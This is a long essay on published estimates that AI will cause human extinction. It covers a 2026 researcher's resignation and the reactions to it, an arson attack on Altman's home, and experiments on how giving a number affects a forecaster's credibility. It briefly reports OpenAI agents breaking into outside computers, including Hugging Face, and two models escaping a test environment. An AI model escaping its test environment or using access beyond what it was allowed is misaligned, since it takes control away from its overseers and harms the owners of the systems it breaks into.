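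*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, handles financial interest sensibly. It flags everyone who leads or co-founded a company building the most advanced AI, and explains that the flag is not an accusation of dishonesty. Discounting those people still leaves many others, including the guests at Oxford in 2008, who were not selling chatbots, and Bengio and Hinton, who had no AI company to promote when they gave their figures.

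### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and his plan to kill Altman, and that appeared to name other AI executives. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

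On the Sunday, a day before prosecutors filed the complaint, White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Several people replied that AI executives had themselves warned of disaster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Altman had signed the extinction statement in 2023. After the attack, he wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

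Safety groups immediately condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the safety community. But Covarrubias also said that people can misread arguments with such high stakes as permission for extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation requires constant work.

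The suspect had posted 34 messages over two years on the public forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. On the forum of a more confrontational group, Stop AI, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators said yes, and he stopped posting (Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

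Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. She also cited a scare in November 2025, when callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping together violent extremists and people who want regulation or a pause.

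Abrams (2026), an extremism researcher at George Washington University, argues more carefully for a causal link in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. She says that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and find extreme acts easier to justify, as Islamic State recruits did. She also reports that, before the attack, the suspect told podcast makers that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race".

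The suspect's fear of extinction therefore looks like a large part of his motive, if the allegations are true. But Krishnan's charge also requires evidence that warnings from the people he calls doomers gave the suspect this belief or pushed him from belief to violence, and that he would not have attacked without them. None of the published reports shows this. Abrams cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anybody, so apocalyptic belief alone can't explain an attack, although it could still make one slightly more likely in a very large audience.

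There is even less evidence against stating probabilities. The passages the press quoted from the document contain no percentage, and "impending" suggests near-certainty, which Hinton's 10% to 20% does not. Abrams wants AI leaders to discuss the risks openly but soberly. A probability for a specific outcome over a specific period seems closer to her advice than a slogan about the last days of humanity.

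Unproven blame for the firebomb attack did some harm even to campaigners who had ruled out violence in advance. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organisation, was on her way to a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the firebomb. She said the group was "being really smeared". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

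### Secure seniors and exposed juniors

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. His warnings did not stop him from winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. Christiano published his estimates in April 2023 and a year later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Lina Khan, while chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and said this made her a techno-optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor found this bewildering, but it did not become a scandal.

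Amodei kept his access as well. When he answered Sacks, he could point to a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million and a recent good conversation with President Trump. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures that Jeremy Kahn cites. The company might have done even better with a quieter chief executive, but it is hard to believe that the difference was large.

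The costs to these people were mostly personal. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes the psychological strain of coming to terms with the risks of his field. He also complains that the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never told anyone.

Stating a high p(doom) can raise a person's standing among those who share it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety cause. If so, a researcher at a safety organisation may lose standing by giving a low one.

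People without a Turing Award had more to lose, but in the best-documented case the threatened penalty was for criticising an employer, not for stating a probability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that doom was 70% likely, and kept his job. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. He refused to sign, though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after reporters exposed it that May, and he kept the shares. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts reached a far larger audience than his posts at OpenAI had.

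Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, put his p(doom) somewhere between 10% and 90% in 2023. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and Anthropic hired him within weeks. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026, saying he hoped to study poetry. He warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, but gave no probability.

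Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Because these people quit, their departures don't show employers punishing anyone for an estimate. They may show that staff who wanted to speak plainly found it easier to leave first, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Reporters recognised the ten people's names or could check their stories. A junior engineer with a work visa, unvested shares and a p(doom) of 30% has good reasons to keep that estimate to herself.

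## What followed when Anthropic researchers publicly backed an extinction warning?

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views two days later.

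Of the three researchers at the centre of the story, only Coxon left. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who publicly backed him, were current Anthropic employees (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

### Three statements and one percentage

Coxon gave a deadline but no probability. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any rival would be less careful. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the safety work fake.

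Hubinger supplied the number within about a day, when he put the chance of AI killing everyone at over 10% within the next decade. This was his own estimate and not a company forecast. It also covered a longer period than Coxon's warning, which ran only to about 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.04

Hubinger plainly didn't think the risk was the same every year. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to the British radio station Gaydio. What worried him, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* explains, was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. His estimate is therefore roughly a product of two others, the chance that somebody builds such a system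 within ten years and the chance that it then kills everyone. With invented numbers:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%

0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%

The people in these two lines agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and disagree only about whether it is coming soon. Much of that week's argument was about the first factor, though hardly anyone described it that way.

Marks, who had said he was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

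Support also came from outside Anthropic. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote, also in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Paul Christiano wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "then most people could die". His warning did not keep him from a role at OpenAI, which announced that same week that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

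### Washington and Westminster

Politicians mostly took the warning at face value. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Semafor reports that he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower danger than the one Hubinger described. Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by banning superintelligence and pausing AI development. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that he arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, at which Hinton and two other specialists would speak for an hour.

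Representative Lori Trahan used the resignation to promote her FRONTIER Act, which would set up federal oversight of advanced models. The day after the resignation, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported complaints from some critics that Congress was doing far too little.

In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and cited Hubinger in a letter to the UN secretary-general and others. Jones noted that opinions ran from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and wrote: "Either way, governments must now step in." This argument lets politicians avoid judging whether 10% is right, but it is weaker than it looks, because marketing hype would not justify a treaty on superintelligence. British politicians also had a new grievance against Anthropic that week, after the Financial Times reported that the company did not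 give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release.

The main dissent came from the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told a conference on Thursday that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in one well-written tweet and said the free market and cooperation with government could reduce the harms.

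Michael also told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month. The department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the safeguards the company wanted on military uses of its models, and the lost work resulted from that dispute. It sounds like a punishment when read alongside Michael's remarks about doom, but the department could hardly have moved that much work in two days, and nothing published that week connects the move to Coxon or Hubinger.

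### The share sale

In June, Anthropic had filed confidentially for its first share sale, and it hoped to list in the autumn at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering the year before, now chaired the president's council of science advisers. He wrote that the sale must be paused until somebody could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower".

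A delay would have been by far the most serious consequence anyone has faced for a statement about extinction. But Sacks's council only gives advice, and an investigator would have had little to look into. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon had revealed no secret information about either company. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared what would come later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

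Sacks's demand for an investigation is also hard to reconcile with his earlier charge that the warnings are a trick to win favourable regulation. If that charge is right, the researchers' claims about danger are false and the investigation should be into the trick. But saying the claims deserve investigation as a risk to buyers of the shares implies that someone was right to make them.

Investors were calmer. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said they were looking at revenue. He thought the attention might help, since it is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company pitches its shares. The reasoning is that if AI is that dangerous, governments and companies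 have to buy more of it to defend themselves.

Not everyone agreed. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some of his peers feared that talk of doom would tempt the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their own. Mark Malek, who manages investments at Siebert, was much more worried about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty update that once wiped out much of the security firm CrowdStrike's value. Extinction would leave shareholders no worse off than everyone else, and no hedge against it would pay out, so the investors' muted reaction is weak evidence of whether they believed Hubinger.

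### A blunder or an advertisement

Much of the public settled on one of two nearly opposite explanations, either that Hubinger had made a terrible mistake and damaged Anthropic by accident, or that he was selling something and had helped the company on purpose.

The argument that this was a blunder is that 10% sounds more alarming to outsiders than to AI researchers. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Among AI researchers, 10% is an ordinary estimate, matching the median in the AI Impacts survey when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger may have written for colleagues who were used to such figures and reached millions of people who had never heard them.

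A blunder normally means saying something unintended or not thought through. At most, Hubinger misjudged the size of his audience. He used his own name, described the state of his own field, and said what he was not worried about.

PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC she was "shocked" and suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Singh's comment about roadshows shows how such marketing could work.

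Coxon's shares are the best evidence against a financial motive, at least in his own case. Anthropic employees have to stay six months before they own any of their stock, and he left after four. Forlini thinks this protects him from the accusation that he stood to make millions from the sale. That is true of Anthropic's shares, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing. Still, announcing that OpenAI is gambling with people's lives would be an unwise way to raise the value of those shares.

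His sacrifice isn't evidence about Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs, and the evidence about them is less direct. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in the field have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before there were any shares to sell. "We do not yet have a plan" would also be a strange thing to say in an advertisement, even one aimed at people who find danger exciting.

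Anthropic's conduct doesn't look like a planned campaign either. It didn't immediately respond to Coxon's resignation, and a spokesperson later made the familiar claim that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company that had arranged the posts would probably have prepared a better response. But Hubinger's warning can be sincere and still help Anthropic's business by raising the price of its shares.

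### Complaints about vagueness and recklessness

Critics faulted Coxon and Hubinger for different reasons, and their complaint about Coxon was that he was too vague. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of any specific negligence that someone could correct. Forlini agreed that Coxon had named no project to cancel, no law to pass and no leader who should resign, though she credited him with making it easier for other researchers to speak.

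The criticism describes the post fairly but expects a kind of evidence that Coxon's claim doesn't need. A whistleblower says that a company broke a rule, whereas Coxon was saying that the companies could follow all their rules and still build something they couldn't control. Internal emails might have strengthened his point about pressure, but they couldn't have settled it. He did make a request, though only to other researchers, whom he urged to consider whether to "call for different conditions".

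Hubinger's critics called him reckless. Cal Newport, in a piece whose title accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions, described the researchers as "bragging" about a weapon they couldn't be sure of controlling. Newport argues that the real danger is one narrow kind of system, in which a company gives an AI agent hacking tools, removes the model's guardrails, and lets it run unsupervised for days. Agents like that broke into outside computers during tests in the summer of 2026. He says companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue.

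That last claim is doubtful. A company could give up the hacking tools and lose little, but customers pay for agents largely because they can work for hours on their own. Newport's distinction is still useful, and Hubinger had made a similar one when he said that present models were low risk. The two disagree about what comes next. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, and in a later essay he calls self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without the technical details. He puts the first factor in the two-factor sum above near zero.

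Newport thinks the danger is imaginary, but he was angry that Hubinger believed in it and went to work anyway. That is consistent, since a man who fires at a crowd with a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded has done something terrible, even though nobody could have been hurt. But Newport's objection is to building the system, which Coxon avoided by leaving, and it would apply just as well if Hubinger had kept his 10% estimate private.

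Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, disputed the forecast more directly. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. Newport also reports that Marcus had called for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. A successful boycott would cost the companies a measurable amount of revenue, though Marcus already had a low opinion of both before Coxon's post.

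### Why this one travelled

People had resigned from AI companies over safety before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the reach of their posts on X.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 150 million in two days |

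X can count the same person more than once, so Coxon may have reached fewer than 150 million people. The gap is still enormous, and seniority can't explain it, since Leike and Sharma had led teams.

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had turned against data centres. Several pollsters found opinion moving from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about electricity prices, while two other polls found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their own area. The timing fits Leike's case, since he resigned when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, so his case is a weak test of this explanation.

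Hostility to data centres may have helped Coxon's post spread, but it wasn't enough by itself. In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The public was already hostile to data centres by then, and two OpenAI models had just escaped from a test environment. The signatories were far more eminent than Coxon, yet the political response to their letter was much smaller.

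Anger about electricity bills is also different from fear of extinction. When The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters around the start of June, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So millions of Americans already held a view at least as alarming as Hubinger's 10% but ranked other issues higher.

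Forlini puts more weight on the summer's hacking incidents, especially the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incidents gave people a concrete example of an AI doing something nobody had asked it to do. They came after Jain's poll, so they could help explain why people were frightened in September by a belief they had ignored in June. But again, the July letter had the same advantage.

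Lichtenberg's other explanation is the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A related idea, the information cascade, works even among perfectly rational people. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the truth two times in three, and they announce their opinions in turn. If the first two both say "worry", a third person whose own evidence points the other way should still say "worry", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. So should the fourth, and everybody after that. A million people may end up agreeing on the strength of what the first two knew, and they will be right no more often than those two were:

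(2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 4/5

As Lichtenberg says, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right. Coxon's post got about 150 times as many views as Sharma's, while opposition to data centres had roughly doubled. A cascade can explain that gap, which the polls can't, because attention attracts more attention and can turn a small difference into a huge one. But the same explanation would fit almost any post that went viral, and nobody could have used it to pick this one in advance.

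A simpler explanation may be that the posts were different. Leike had complained about his company's priorities, and Sharma about a whole set of crises, with a footnote on the "poly-crisis" that Gizmodo mocked. The July letter asked for policy tools. Coxon wrote "kill us all" and gave a date, and a senior colleague still at the company replied that he was correct and attached a percentage. Any of these differences could have mattered. With a handful of cases and half a dozen differences between them, nobody can say how much of the attention was due to the percentage.

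### The days after

Coxon gave several interviews and said he was leaving the industry. The response had surprised him. "I wasn't actually hoping for any big response, really," he said on September 13, in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

The day before, Dario Amodei had published a letter titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on AI companies to slow down. Coxon thought it was "great" and a substantial step toward what he wanted. The uproar may have led Amodei to publish sooner, but it probably didn't change his mind, since some of Anthropic's co-founders had signed the July letter and earlier that week the company's spokesperson had already backed a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models.

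It is unknown whether the warning changed public opinion. One poll found that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported an AI bill from two progressive lawmakers, but Common Dreams reported it the day after Coxon resigned, too soon for it to show much about his effect. The annual Bentley-Gallup survey found that Americans, especially young adults, grew less positive about AI in 2026, but Axios describes that trend as older than the extinction scare. A pollster could learn more by repeating The Argument's two questions, since the share of people who rank AI among their top issues could double from 6% even if the share who think extinction is likely stays near 27%.

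Anthropic did not publicly disown Hubinger or Marks in the days after their posts, and no report from that week describes either of them losing a job or a role. Perhaps the company did not mind what they had said, which was close to what its chief executive had been saying for years. It also had little choice, because firing a safety researcher for agreeing that the company lacked a plan would have been very damaging a month before it sold shares, and would have been stronger evidence for Coxon's point about pressure than any leaked email. A less famous employee who said the same thing in a quieter week would not have had that protection.

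## Does giving a number cost the speaker credibility in experiments?

Experiments have compared how much people trust forecasters who express the same forecast in different forms, so far mostly using forecasts about floods, volcanoes and share prices. No one can test how people would have reacted in September 2026 if Evan Hubinger had written "a real possibility" instead of a percentage.

### Numbers against words

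In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 online participants read about an erupting volcano. Some read a volcanologist's forecast that lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 km, some read that there was a 20% likelihood, and the rest read both the word and the number, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had flowed past 3.5 km.

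The expert lost credibility whatever form the forecast took. The loss was largest when the expert had said only "unlikely" and smallest when the expert had said only "20%". The form of the forecast accounted for about 8% of the variation in these losses, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. It accounted for 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been, although "20%" and "unlikely" are equally correct if they mean the same thing.

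A second experiment, with 243 people and a scenario involving a flood or a forest fire, gave nearly the same result (9%). Experts who gave a range of 10–30% did as well as those who said 20%. In a third experiment, with 246 people, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. Combining a word with the number helped only when the number came first. "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" did significantly worse than the number alone, but "20% likelihood (unlikely)" did not.

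Jenkins and colleagues think the word "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so the forecast seems wrong if the event does happen. A figure of 20% on its own draws attention less clearly to either outcome.

The ratings from before the lava arrived are more useful to somebody deciding whether to publish a number. In all three experiments, whether the expert gave a number or a word had no robust effect on credibility at that stage. It also made no consistent difference to participants' decisions, such as whether to evacuate a city or pay for insurance.

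These experiments covered only forecasters who looked wrong afterwards. Robert Collins and David Mandel, two psychologists in Canada, added forecasters who looked right in two experiments, one with 258 people and one with 601. Participants imagined following the advice of a financial adviser who said that a company's shares were "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave a percentage of similar meaning. They then learned what the shares had done and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and share of the credit or blame. The table shows the gap between words and numbers in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.8 is a large one.

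| Forecast | What the shares did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | Rose | Numbers ahead by 0.96 | Numbers ahead by 0.80 |
| Low chance of a rise | Fell | Words ahead by 0.80 | Words ahead by 0.46 |
| High chance of a rise | Rose or fell | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The top row confirms what Jenkins and colleagues found. The middle row rules out the simplest explanation, that people simply prefer numbers. Collins and Mandel think listeners treat a forecast as advice. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy", so the adviser gets more credit if the shares fall and more blame if they rise. "A 20% chance of a rise" is more ambiguous advice, and people hold the adviser less responsible whether the shares rise or fall.

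In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel asked participants how clearly the adviser had recommended buying or not buying. An adviser's credibility depended strongly on whether a clear recommendation had turned out well. Once they accounted for that, the numerical accuracy of the forecast made almost no difference. Verbal forecasts also conveyed probabilities poorly. Participants translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, and their answers varied widely.

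People can judge a forecast of human extinction only while extinction has not happened, so the middle row applies and the top row does not. Numbers did worse than words in the middle row, but the word used there was "unlikely". People who want to warn about AI tend to choose phrases such as "a real possibility", which direct attention to the disaster. If Collins and Mandel are right about advice, such a phrase should hurt a forecaster's credibility at least as much as "10%" when the disaster has not happened, though nobody seems to have tested this.

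Speakers can also slant words more easily than numbers. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) paid some participants to persuade their listeners. In one experiment members of the public described the chances of abstract events, and in another academics described research findings to policymakers. The incentive to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and the slanted words persuaded listeners. A listener who suspects that a speaker is trying to persuade them therefore has some reason to prefer a number, though this doesn't establish that listeners reward speakers who give one.

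Admitting that a number is uncertain seems to reduce trust in the speaker very little. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, about figures such as unemployment and global temperature. When a figure came with a numerical range, people noticed the uncertainty but trusted the source about as much as they did without the range. Vague verbal statements that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust slightly more. These were facts about the present, though, and a range around last month's unemployment rate is much easier to accept than a range around the probability of a catastrophe.

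### Blame in intelligence work

In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that intelligence analysts may be easier to blame when they give a vague estimate than when they give a clear number, because critics can make a vague judgment look worse than it was. Analysts have worried for decades that the opposite is true.

His best example is the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance" of success. The officer who wrote the phrase meant about a three in ten chance. Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan, and after it failed he complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work", which he could hardly have said if they had written "30%".

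Friedman reviewed criticism of past intelligence failures and found that analysts got into trouble for failing to engage seriously with uncertainty as often as for being specific, according to a review by Heard (2019), also titled *War and Chance*. Heard, a CIA officer writing under a pen name, adds that policymakers remember their own history flatteringly, so a president's complaint about his advisers is doubtful evidence of what they did wrong.

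The historical record is also statistically skewed, because American intelligence agencies mostly avoided numbers throughout the twentieth century. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of every 100 estimates were vague and that critics chose their targets at random. Then 95% of the estimates they attacked would be vague, even though vagueness had done the analysts no harm. A fair comparison would have to include the vague estimates that nobody criticized, and very few historians write about those.

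Random assignment avoids this problem, and Friedman combined the history with survey experiments. He concluded that people often criticise analysts unfairly, but that this doesn't necessarily give analysts a reason to distort or blur their judgments. Jenkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues on forecasts of a terrorist attack. When events went against the forecast, people blamed the analyst less and found them more credible if they had given a range of probabilities rather than a single percentage. Jenkins and colleagues found no such advantage for ranges with floods and fires, so it may depend on the subject.

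The largest experiment in this field measured participants' decisions but not their trust in the analyst. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants proposals for risky action, with the chances described in words or in numbers. Participants who read numbers were less willing to approve the action and more willing to gather information first, contrary to many officials' fear that numbers would look too scientific and make leaders reckless. However, when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were bad at estimating. Switching from words to percentages may therefore hurt a speaker's credibility later, if overconfident estimates turn out to be wrong.

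People who ask for a number can also be annoyed by the answers they get. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama later said that such figures "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". He was complaining about how widely the estimates varied and what to do with them, and none of the advisers seems to have lost standing for giving a percentage. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary much more widely than the advisers' estimates did.

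### Worst cases and advocacy

The volcanologist's 20% was not very alarming. Lauren Howe and colleagues tested a forecast closer to a worst case in a nationally representative survey of 1,174 American adults. Some read only that scientists expected the sea to rise about four feet in a century. Others also read a worst case of seven feet, and a third group read both that worst case and a best case of one foot. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* reports that giving both ends of the range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. Giving only the worst case did not raise trust.

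Half of the participants then read another sentence saying that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among people who had seen both ends of the range, the added sentence eliminated the gain in trust. The share with high trust was 4.9 percentage points lower than among those who had read only the four-foot estimate.

The size of that drop is uncertain. If the six groups were about equal, each had roughly 200 people, and chance alone would produce a gap of five points about three times in ten. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference of nearly 13 points between the two results. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe (2019) uses the sentence "Too much uncertainty backfires" to summarize the storm-surge result.

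Geoffrey Hinton's AI risk estimate of 10% to 20% has an upper and lower bound, like the sea-level range. But an honest researcher giving such an estimate would also have to say that it is a gut feeling and that nobody knows what future AI systems will be like. These caveats resemble the one about storm surge. If the result transfers to AI, explaining how little supports the range would lose the researcher the trust gained by giving it.

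In 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had 97 Berkeley students read an article on global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. The hopeful ending reduced scepticism about warming among students generally. The dire ending increased it among those who believed strongly that the world is just and people get what they deserve. In a second study, with 45 people, Feinberg and Willer had some participants unscramble sentences about a just world to bring the idea to mind. Those participants were more sceptical after watching alarming videos, and less willing to cut their own emissions.

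With only 142 participants, these studies are weak evidence that messages of doom put audiences off, even though people often cite them as proof. They also measured belief in global warming, not trust in the article's author, but a reader who rejects a warning probably thinks less of whoever wrote it too. A much larger project, which Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues ran with 59,440 people in 63 countries, tested eleven ways of communicating about the climate. The gloomy message increased sharing of climate information the most, but it reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees. This project didn't measure trust in the speaker either.

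For a 2017 paper, John Kotcher and colleagues measured the credibility of a fictional climate scientist. They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a statement by him, ranging from a plain research finding through a description of the dangers to a demand for a particular policy. His credibility was about equally high in five versions, including the warning and a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It dropped only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

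That is probably the most reassuring result for a scientist who wants to warn the public. It suggests that readers react more to which policy a speaker supports than to his supporting one at all, much as Kahn's shelters offended people who accepted his death tolls. Audiences also judge a speaker by the danger he chooses to discuss, and *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that this choice affected how people saw a scientist's politics as well as his credibility. But the scientist in Kotcher and colleagues' experiment gave no probability of catastrophe, and most Americans had already heard warnings like his many times.

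### Putting a price on lives

Some listeners are offended by a calculation whether or not they think it is accurate. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money. Participants read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Some read that he decided quickly, others that he deliberated for a long time.

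Participants were angriest at the director who thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought less of him if he agonised first than if he decided at once, because they objected to his considering the exchange at all. In another version, where he had to choose between Johnny and a second sick child, people admired him more for taking his time.

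Another experiment in the same series tested reactions to probabilities by asking participants to advise an insurance executive on whether to charge more in neighbourhoods with more fires. Most were willing to use the statistics until they learned that the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly black. Politically liberal participants then rejected the higher premiums, though the fire risk was the same. Tetlock and colleagues called such figures "forbidden base rates". The participants objected to acting on the number but did not dispute its accuracy.

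Mock jurors treat companies similarly. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people value risks to life, gave almost 500 Americans eligible for jury service a case in which a car maker had left out a safety improvement. Jurors punished the company more heavily if it had first compared the improvement's cost with the number of lives at stake than if it had made no comparison, although its cars were no safer in the second case. They awarded higher damages when the company had placed a higher value on each life, probably because the larger figure gave them a larger starting point.

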